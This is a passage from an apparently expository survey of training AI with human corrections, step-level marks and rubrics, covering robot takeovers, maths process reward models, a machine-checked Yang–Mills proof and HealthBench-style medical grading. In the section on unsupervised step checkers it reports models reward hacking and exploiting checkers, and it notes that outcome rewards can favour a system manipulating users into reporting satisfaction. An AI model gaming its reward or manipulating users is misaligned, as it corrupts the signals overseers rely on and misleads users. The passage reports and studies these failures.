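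### RECAP: corrections for a general-purpose robot

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. By 2025, many robots ran on vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) introduced RECAP, a method for improving such a model with its own practice runs and operators' corrections.

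RECAP also has a value function, but it uses a different reward, which Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026) adopt in *DexPIE*. Each step subtracts one point and failure subtracts many more, so on successful runs the value is roughly minus the number of steps left. Suppose the estimate is 40 steps left, and after the robot takes 10 steps it drops to 25. The total is now 35, which is 5 fewer than the original estimate, so the advantage of those movements is 5. If the estimate had dropped only to 38, the total would have been 48 and the advantage −8.

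RECAP labels each stretch of movement good if its advantage is above a threshold and bad otherwise. The model trains on every stretch, with the label as an extra input, and developers set the label to "good" when they deploy the robot. This way the model can learn from failed runs without imitating them.

After this training, Physical Intelligence's robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso drinks on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work finished in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Halving the failure rate can double output by itself only if the robot originally failed at least about two-thirds of its attempts. If it failed less often than that, some of the gain must have come from working faster.

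RECAP uses estimated advantage to check the robot's own movements. According to *ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG Robotics and three universities, RECAP treats the operator's corrections as good regardless of their estimated advantage.

### How good the corrections are

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether operators deserve this trust. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it trained on three tasks with HIL-SERL. To judge their corrections, the researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task, along with a value function that estimated how quickly that policy could finish the task from any position.

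The operators mostly stepped in when progress had stalled. Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, but it had made less progress over the preceding steps. A rule based on stalling caught 61% of takeovers in data not used to tune it, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the takeovers predicted by the stalling rule were real.

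If operators intervene when a robot stalls, they presumably don't correct one that makes steady progress in a harmful way, such as by pressing a component too hard.

The operator's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the operator. Choosing between the two at random would give 50%. On average, a correcting action led to a route about three times as long as the best route, compared with about twice as long for actions in human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended further from its goal than it started.

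These figures may be a little unfair to the operators. The value function scores each action as if the strong policy took over afterwards, so it may undervalue a move that sets up a different but sensible plan, such as reaching for the left side of an object when the strong policy would reach for the right. The operators also worked with two camera views and a desktop controller, and had to start from positions they hadn't chosen. Still, a developer who treats every correction as the right answer would be training on a lot of errors.

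This problem is worse with a humanoid robot. The operator in *ROVE* wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot with her body and hands. When she takes over, her pose has to match the robot's, and even skilled operators hesitate or pull back a hand while they adjust. The researchers trained one policy to copy these corrections, as HG-DAgger does. That policy did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone and often moved hesitantly.

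### Using corrections as guidance

Even a poor correction can be useful if it takes the robot somewhere it would not have gone by itself. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, therefore gives a small bonus to actions taken during a takeover, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions. It also weakly encourages the robot to copy them. In the long run, an action keeps a high value only if it leads to success.

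With an ordinary value function, the bonus could easily train the robot to get stuck. Suppose the bonus is 0.5, the discount is 0.97, and the robot jams a peg just before the operator takes over. Jamming the peg would gain 0.97 × 0.5 ≈ 0.49 in value because it leads to an action that earns the bonus. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value functions. The first predicts only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current action but takes the value of later steps from the first, so the bonus never raises the value of the mistake that caused the takeover. The bonus has less effect as takeovers become rarer.

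Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL and a version without the bonus on two tasks with a pair of real robot arms. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other version never succeeded. Q-OIL also poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10, though that is a small sample. The operator controlled 18% of the training steps on the backpack task, down from 25%, and 11% on the pouring task, down from 24%.

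*ROVE* deals with bad corrections by changing the value function. It places the penalty for failure at the end of the operator's adjustment period, so her hesitant movements count as part of the robot's failure, not the recovery. It also gives more weight to good outcomes. If one recorded run finished in 20 steps and another took 60 from the same position, an ordinary value function would learn the average, 40. One that weights better-than-expected outcomes nine times as heavily as worse ones would learn 24, which is closer to what a competent recovery can achieve. Hesitant corrections then fall short of the estimate and are labelled "bad".

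Over three rounds of practice and correction, *ROVE*'s success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. It also did better on average than the researchers' own version of RECAP on the same robot.

Liao and colleagues work with a robot hand and replace RECAP's good-or-bad labels with a continuous score, so a slightly useful movement counts for less than a very useful one. When the robot fails, they reset the scene to an earlier stage, and the operator steps in before the point where it failed. The value function then learns from a failed run and a corrected one that started from similar positions. They report a 37.3% improvement in success rate over a policy trained on demonstrations.

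### How a robot can become better than its teacher

A robot rewarded for finishing the task need not copy the operator's bad habits. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers deliberately gave a robot a roundabout, 99-step demonstration of inserting a plug. The trained policy took 54 steps. Training discounted the reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so success was worth 0.19 after 54 steps and only 0.05 after 99, which strongly favoured the shorter route. In the Q-OIL study, the policies that operators had helped to train also ended up choosing actions with higher estimated values than the operators' own.

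This works because the reward depends on the physical result, such as whether a memory card is in its slot, and not on the operator's opinion. The robot can therefore succeed in a way the operator never thought of. Go programs have gone further and surpassed expert players without learning from their games. InstructGPT's reward, by contrast, was an estimate of what people preferred.

The robot's reward can still be wrong. HIL-SERL's success classifier was generally right more than 95% of the time, but a robot practising for hours may reach positions that the classifier mistakes for success. Luo and colleagues sometimes collected extra examples of these false positives to retrain the classifier.

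### Automating the takeovers

HIL-SERL needs an operator's attention throughout training, so researchers have tried to replace most human corrections with automatic ones. Liu and colleagues' system, AutoSERL, uses simple rules and one demonstration. When the robot's hand strays more than two centimetres from the recorded path, the system usually guides it back. If the hand gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration. The system stops intervening once the robot can succeed with little help. Without this rule, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked and then declined, apparently because the policy had come to rely on the interventions.

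AutoSERL reached a perfect score at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. It learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. But the objects in this comparison always started in the same place, which suits a system that follows one recorded path.

Deng and colleagues' system, UniIntervene, intervenes when the estimated value stops rising, much as Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people do. It then finds a similar moment in a memory of past takeovers and steers towards the position that followed. Compared with HIL-SERL, UniIntervene reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised average success from 81% to 88%.

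The same laboratory later published a successor that learns during training when to help and when to leave the robot alone. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, compared all four systems on five tasks:

| System | Training steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

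AutoSERL did worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own tests, partly because its single demonstration didn't cover every kind of failure. In one run, the gripper closed without catching a ring. AutoSERL returned the gripper to the recorded path, and the robot continued without the ring.

The saving depends on how readily the operator steps in. With HIL-SERL, she controlled 30.5% of the steps on a whiteboard-wiping task in the laboratory's first paper and 63.1% on a task of the same name in its second.

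UniIntervene++ still gives the robot a lot of help. Automatic controllers ran about 55% of its training steps, and one of them follows a structured plan for the task, with steps such as reopening the gripper and trying again after a missed grasp. When Lin and colleagues removed that controller, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so the plan probably now supplies some of the expertise that an operator used to provide. A person also remains on call to stop the robot if it does something unsafe. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task, and if that person has to watch throughout, the system saves them much less work than the 0.8% suggests.

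## Mathematics: learning from marks on each step

Like HIL-SERL's robots, a model that solves mathematics problems can often get its reward from a direct check, in which a computer compares its final answer with the known one. But a student who wants to learn the method also needs the steps leading to that answer to be right.

### A right answer from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give a real example from a language model. Julia's boat has sprung a leak and takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows towards the shore. She rows twenty feet in sixteen seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. How much water has the boat taken on when she gets there? The answer is 16 litres, and the model got it like this (slightly shortened):

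| Step | Label from the outcome | Label from marking the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Julia rows 20 / 16 = 1.25 feet per second | right | right |
| The shore is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet away | right | right |
| For every ten feet, the boat takes in 2 / 10 = 0.2 litres | right | wrong |
| Over 80 feet, it takes in 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres | right | wrong |
| Final answer: 16 | right | wrong |

The boat takes in 0.2 litres per foot, not per ten feet, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, not 1.6. The final answer then appears as 16 with no explanation.

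Training on this solution under outcome supervision makes the two mistakes more likely, along with everything else in it. In process supervision, a person finds the first mistake, and that step and every later one count as wrong.

Either kind of label can train a reward model. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, while a process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are correct.

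### DeepMind's comparison on school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. They tested 91 people on finding the first major mistake in a solution, and 21 passed. After dropping four of the 21 for inconsistent marking, they had marks on 1,560 solutions.

They also treated imitation of worked solutions as a form of process supervision, since a worked solution shows every step. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them:

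| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

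The two kinds of training gave similar final answers. Training on final answers required people to provide only a number for each question instead of a page of working, but the models trained on worked solutions made far fewer reasoning errors.

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model cut reasoning errors nearly as much as the process reward model. Its predictions matched the human marks on steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

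The figures for reasoning errors are rough. The raters agreed closely when they looked for the first mistake in the training solutions (kappa 0.915), but much less when they judged whether a solution with a right answer was sound throughout (kappa 0.34). The 11.4% in the table would be 4.8% if both raters had to object to a solution and 18.0% if one objection were enough, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% means very little.

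### PRM800K

OpenAI repeated the comparison the next year with a stronger model, harder problems and much more feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used versions of GPT-4 and the MATH dataset of competition problems for school students. The human feedback, a dataset called PRM800K, consists of about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions.

The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. To get the job, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. OpenAI kept adding test questions to their work and removed people whose marking got worse.

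A reward model usually learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes, so OpenAI mainly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. In a smaller simulation, solutions chosen this way were as useful as about 2.6 times as many chosen at random. Labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept labelling costs down.

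The process reward model scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying the probabilities. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.98^5 = 0.90. If one of the five gets 0.30, the score falls to 0.28. This rule penalizes long solutions a little, since twenty steps at 0.98 give only 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score would avoid that, but it worked slightly less well.

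Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They measured something narrower, called best-of-N: the model writes N solutions, the reward model picks one, and a computer checks its final answer. With 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, the results that Lightman and colleagues (2024) give in the conference version of the paper were:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
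|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

A majority vote can't find an answer that the model rarely gives. When the model was asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, only about one solution in a thousand was right, so there were probably only a couple of correct ones among the 1,860 solutions. The process reward model ranked one of them first.

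The two reward models had different training data, so the gap between them may not come only from the type of supervision. The outcome model learned from over ten times as many solutions, while the process model learned mostly from solutions chosen to be deceptive. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and all the small models trained on the same solutions. Process supervision still gave better results at every amount of data. A small amount of it did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which they think explains DeepMind's result.

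Even after training on the human marks, the process reward model missed some mistakes. In one example, it accepted a wrong solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The model solving the problem counted five ways to swap matching balls, one for each colour, out of 30 possibilities, and answered 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the colour he was given and can return either.

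OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also presents the method as a safety measure, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. Whether grading a model's private reasoning keeps it honest is a separate question, discussed in a later section. OpenAI did not know how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

### Estimating the marks automatically

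Few developers wanted to pay for another 800,000 labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with a simple procedure: cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it eight times, and see how many of the finished solutions reach the known answer. Suppose this gives the following results for Julia's boat:

| Cut off after | Completions that reach 16 | Estimated quality | Label if one success is enough | Human label |
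|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 feet per second | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | good | right |
| 80 feet | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | good | right |
| 0.2 litres for every ten feet | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | good | wrong |
| 1.6 litres | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | good | wrong |

The drop from 0.88 to 0.25 shows roughly where the solution went wrong. But *Math-Shepherd* trained its process reward model on yes-or-no labels, because they suited a standard training pipeline. These labels count a step as good if even one completion from it succeeds, so they miss both mistakes here. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that this problem is worse with models that reread and correct their own work, since they can often recover from a bad step.

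A correct step can also be labeled bad. If the step leads into a hard part of the problem that the model gets through only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight completions will fail and the step will count as bad.

The procedure also takes a lot of computing. *Beyond the First Error* labelled nearly a million steps this way and used about 23,040 hours on A100 chips, or more than two and a half years on a single chip. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) avoids much of this computing by repeatedly halving the part of the solution it searches for the first mistake. If some completions from the midpoint succeed, it searches the second half next, and otherwise the first. A 16-step solution then needs checking at four points instead of 16, which takes 32 completions instead of 128.

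Researchers can check such labels against *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of 3,400 solutions in which human experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. It also gives an idea of how often outcome supervision rewards bad reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step for school word problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for olympiad problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Current models may do better on the same problems than the older ones that wrote these solutions, but this share rose with difficulty for every model tested.

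*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from different sources. On ProcessBench, PRM800K's human labels gave the best results with the least data, and labels from completions gave the worst. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, probably because that task counts only final answers. Completions estimate how likely a solution is to end with the right answer, whereas a good step checker will sometimes reject a right answer because of the way the model reached it.

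### Reinforcement learning against known answers

A simpler method has since become standard for training models, as opposed to choosing among their solutions. It rewards the model whenever its final answer is right, without marking the steps. People still supply the problems and answers, but nobody has to read the model's solutions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare answers or run tests.

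Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value function, as HIL-SERL does. For a language model, that usually means a second network about as large as the first. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another:

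advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer.

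The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible. For each answer, it is:

min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × KL

Here A is the advantage, and r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, which stops a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once. The last term is a penalty, like InstructGPT's, for drifting from a reference model.

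*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every piece of a word in an answer gets the same advantage. In the solution to Julia's boat problem, the third step would therefore get the same advantage as the second. Over many attempts, this partly corrects itself. If the mistake about litres leads to the right answer one time in ten, and the correct step does so nine times in ten, most solutions with the mistake will score below average. But the reward doesn't remove a faulty step that usually leads to the right answer.

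GRPO also learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong, because every answer's reward is 0 and therefore equals the average. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give this as a reason to keep working on process reward models, which can still distinguish a solution that failed at the last step from one that failed at the first.

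### Step checkers trained without marks on steps

By 2026, researchers were training process reward models with few human marks or none. An early attempt, *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), treats every step as right if the final answer is right, and as wrong otherwise. This produces many false labels, so the model can also assign some probability to "unsure", which lets it discount them.

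*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) got much further with a method called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step, and then says whether the answer is right. The model is trained with GRPO, and its reward depends only on that final verdict. Checking the steps carefully helps the model reach the correct verdict, so training also improves the marks. The training used just 3,200 solutions, each labelled only as right or wrong overall.

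*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes uPRM, a method that trains a checker without even the final answers. To score a possible position for the first mistake, uPRM places a plus sign after each step before it and a minus sign after the mistake, then calculates the probability that a language model gives to those signs. If the model gives a plus sign 90% after the first step, and a plus sign 40% and a minus sign 60% after the second, the score for a first mistake at step two is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The method scores several solutions together, using earlier ones as examples for later ones, and trains the checker to choose positions with high scores. Without a correction, the scores were too high when every solution received the same mark.

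ProcessBench scores use a measure called F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions where a checker finds the first mistake with the share of sound solutions it accepts. It is low if either share is low. On the hardest set, FreePRM found the first mistake in 27.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 72.6% of sound ones, for an F1 of 40.1. These are the averages over the four sets of problems:

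| Step checker | Labels used to train it | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Estimated from completions | 28.9 |
| uPRM, 14 billion weights | None | 48.4 |
| FreePRM, 7 billion weights | Final answers | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human marks from PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No training as a checker | 60.3 |
| TIPS on Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Final answers | 85.2 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | No training as a checker | 87.9 |

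TIPS starts from a newer model that reasons before it marks. That model already beat the one trained on PRM800K without any training as a checker, so TIPS's higher score doesn't show that final answers are better labels than human marks. Training with TIPS still made a large difference, raising the score from 60.3 to 85.2. On a related model that doesn't reason at length by default, TIPS scored 77.7, against 61.7 for a recent method that uses completions.

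Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the steps are known

Suppose half of the solutions are right and the model can't tell which without reasoning, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If 10% of its verdicts after reasoning are wrong, that subtracts 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps still leaves 0.1 bits of doubt about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps. The doubt that remains after knowing the steps is larger when wrong steps often lead to right answers. It is also larger for agents that search the web or use software, where a bad move need not ruin the task. On such tasks, TIPS raised the accuracy of finding the first error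 only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

A high ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee that a checker is useful. When Gadetsky and colleagues had nine supervised checkers and uPRM each choose among eight solutions, the checkers' choices averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% on three sets of problems, while perfect choices would have scored 69.1%. uPRM worked better as a training reward than a checker trained on PRM800K's human marks. A mathematics model rewarded by the PRM800K checker began reward hacking within 50 rounds, and its training collapsed. With uPRM, the same model finished training and solved 82.9% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 80.1% when the reward came from known answers. However, a general-purpose model learned to exploit both checkers.

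Human marks remain useful in small amounts. Gan and colleagues use a fifth of PRM800K together with a larger set of outcome labels. Their checker estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a sound argument and that it repairs a broken one:

probability of being sound now = probability before × (1 − break) + (1 − probability before) × repair

Suppose an argument is 90% likely to be sound. If the next step has a 5% chance of breaking a sound argument and a 30% chance of repairing a flawed one, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first mistake, so its marks include no examples of repairs. The outcome labels help to provide that missing information.

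### Machine-checked proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer. But mathematicians can write it in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can then check that every step follows from the earlier ones. This check is as strict as process supervision can get. Yang and colleagues include acceptance by a proof checker among the rewards that can train a model without a person judging each attempt.

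In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which were announced in 2000. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. It requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

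The checker determines whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may not be the one people meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers, so a theorem about differences can be true in Lean and false on paper. The definitions in a physical theory leave more room for such mismatches. Mathematicians have long had rigorous four-dimensional quantum theories in which particles never affect one another, so a definition loose enough to admit one of them would make the problem far easier and the result far less interesting.

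That is a job for people who know the subject. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. A computer had already checked the inferences, so their acceptance mainly confirms that the theorem is the right one. In PRM800K, by contrast, a labeller might have had to decide whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7).

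Experts also have to judge how important a result is, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether it proves a trivial identity or solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. They must identify whose ideas the result uses, too. In the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that the earlier human work behind the proof was not properly credited. Rewarding valid proofs would not have corrected this, because missing references don't make a proof invalid.

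## Health chatbots: learning from doctors' marking criteria

A chatbot could give many different acceptable answers to a parent asking about a feverish baby, and medicine has nothing like a proof checker to verify them. Developers therefore test health chatbots, and increasingly train them, with rubrics that list what a good answer should contain and avoid.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a parent writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A doctor might write the five criteria below, and a grader marks two answers against them:

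| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | 10 | met | not met |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 5 | met | met |
| Asks how she took the temperature | 3 | not met | met |
| Advises her to keep feeding the baby | 2 | met | met |
| Suggests ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −6 | met | not met |

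HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical rubrics, turns these verdicts into a score like this:

score = total points of the criteria met / total of the positive points

Answer A scores (10 + 5 + 2 − 6) / 20 = 0.55, and answer B scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 20 = 0.50. Answer B scores almost as well even though it never tells the parent to see a doctor, which matters more than everything else on the list.

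Some developers use a version that gives credit for avoiding bad content:

reward = (positive points met + penalty points avoided) / total of all points, ignoring signs

Under this rule, A gets 17 / 26 = 0.65 and B gets 16 / 26 = 0.62. In training, the model answers without seeing the rubric, and the score for its answer is usually the reward for GRPO.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The conversations are partly synthetic and partly produced by people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The benchmark has 48,562 marking criteria, nearly ten per conversation, each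 worth between −10 and 10 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the rubrics to check Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated OpenAI's test of this grader on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, with macro-F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.681 respectively. Macro-F1 averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't score well by always answering "met".

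That is a low bar, because the physicians often disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of them. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa, which corrects for chance, of only about 0.36, if every case is treated as having two judges.

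Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explained just 2.4%. The odds that physicians would disagree more than doubled when the conversation left out information that the patient could have supplied. Physicians disagreed no more often than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

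Disagreements over single criteria can add up to large differences in score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, more than four times the gap between answers A and B above. Differences like this mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of questions if they are random.

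An AI grader that matches physicians on average may still make its own systematic errors. Girish Nadkarni, head of AI and human health at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, warned that AI grading "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", as OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* reports. If a chatbot recommends an outdated dose and the grader marks it correct, the score will not reflect the mistake.

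### What physicians could add to an answer

OpenAI also had physicians answer HealthBench's questions, sometimes starting from a model's answer. Physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but the answers they wrote unaided scored lower than both the models' answers and the edited ones. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 also outscored physicians who worked without a model's answer.

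The Decoder also reports OpenAI's caveat that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, suggests how much this matters. Physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians marked them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. Most of the physicians were residents, but even junior doctors seem unlikely to get two-thirds of a case wrong. They probably left out a lot that they knew or thought unnecessary. A model that writes two pages has an advantage on a test like this even if its main decision is no better.

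### ClinAlign: doctors edit a machine's rubrics

Writing a rubric from scratch takes a doctor a long time, so Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had a language model write the drafts. They started with 103,575 questions from public collections of chatbot conversations, each with competing answers, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Then:

1. Three physicians independently chose the better of two answers.
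2. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the majority's choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria.
3. A physician marked criteria that were wrong or vague and added missing ones.
4. Another physician audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another round.

The three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.47. Agreement was about the same among InstructGPT's contractors, so medical training didn't make the judges any more consistent. It did affect their choices, which matched the original users' preferences only 60–64% of the time.

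In all, 111 physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,173. That is $2.16 and just over five minutes per question. The low cost may partly reflect quick checking. If the total includes the votes, the review and the audit, each of these tasks took about a minute on average, which is hardly enough time to read two answers and a dozen criteria, and 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round.

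Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, on different versions of the rubrics. The grader, the larger Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of a sample of criteria. HealthBench Hard consists of the most difficult HealthBench questions, and the last two columns come from a separate medical test, LLMEval-Med:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
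|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 40.6% | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts edited by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from general principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same questions and differ only in the doctors' editing. Editing accounts for 1.7 points of the 17.7-point gain on HealthBench Hard, and 4.1 of the 10.4 points on the full HealthBench. Lyu and colleagues write that doctors' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but on the safety test the edited rubrics did 3.6 points worse than the drafts.

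The doctors edited GPT-5.1's drafts and also cast the votes on which it based them. Every version in the table used those votes, so we can't tell how much of the jump from 5.2% to 21.2% is due to GPT-5.1 and how much is due to the doctors.

To write rubrics for new questions without further editing, Lyu and colleagues grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to turn them into 119 general principles. Under one principle, an answer to a patient who needs an examination should state the limits of advice given without one. GPT-5.1 picks the principles that fit a question and turns them into criteria. This worked as well as editing rubrics individually. However, the principles, like HealthBench, classify questions partly by whether missing information could resolve the uncertainty, so some of the gain may come from this similarity to the test. With the extra questions, a model with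 30 billion weights scored 33.4% on HealthBench Hard, compared with 31.6% for OpenAI's o3.

### Whether imitation would have been enough

Lyu and colleagues turned to rubric rewards after imitation failed in a pilot study. They gave GPT-5.1 3,000 HealthBench questions, each with its rubric and a physician's ideal answer, and had it write three answers to each question. The 4-billion-weight model was then trained to imitate these 9,000 answers. Its score on the training questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions rose and fell without lasting improvement.

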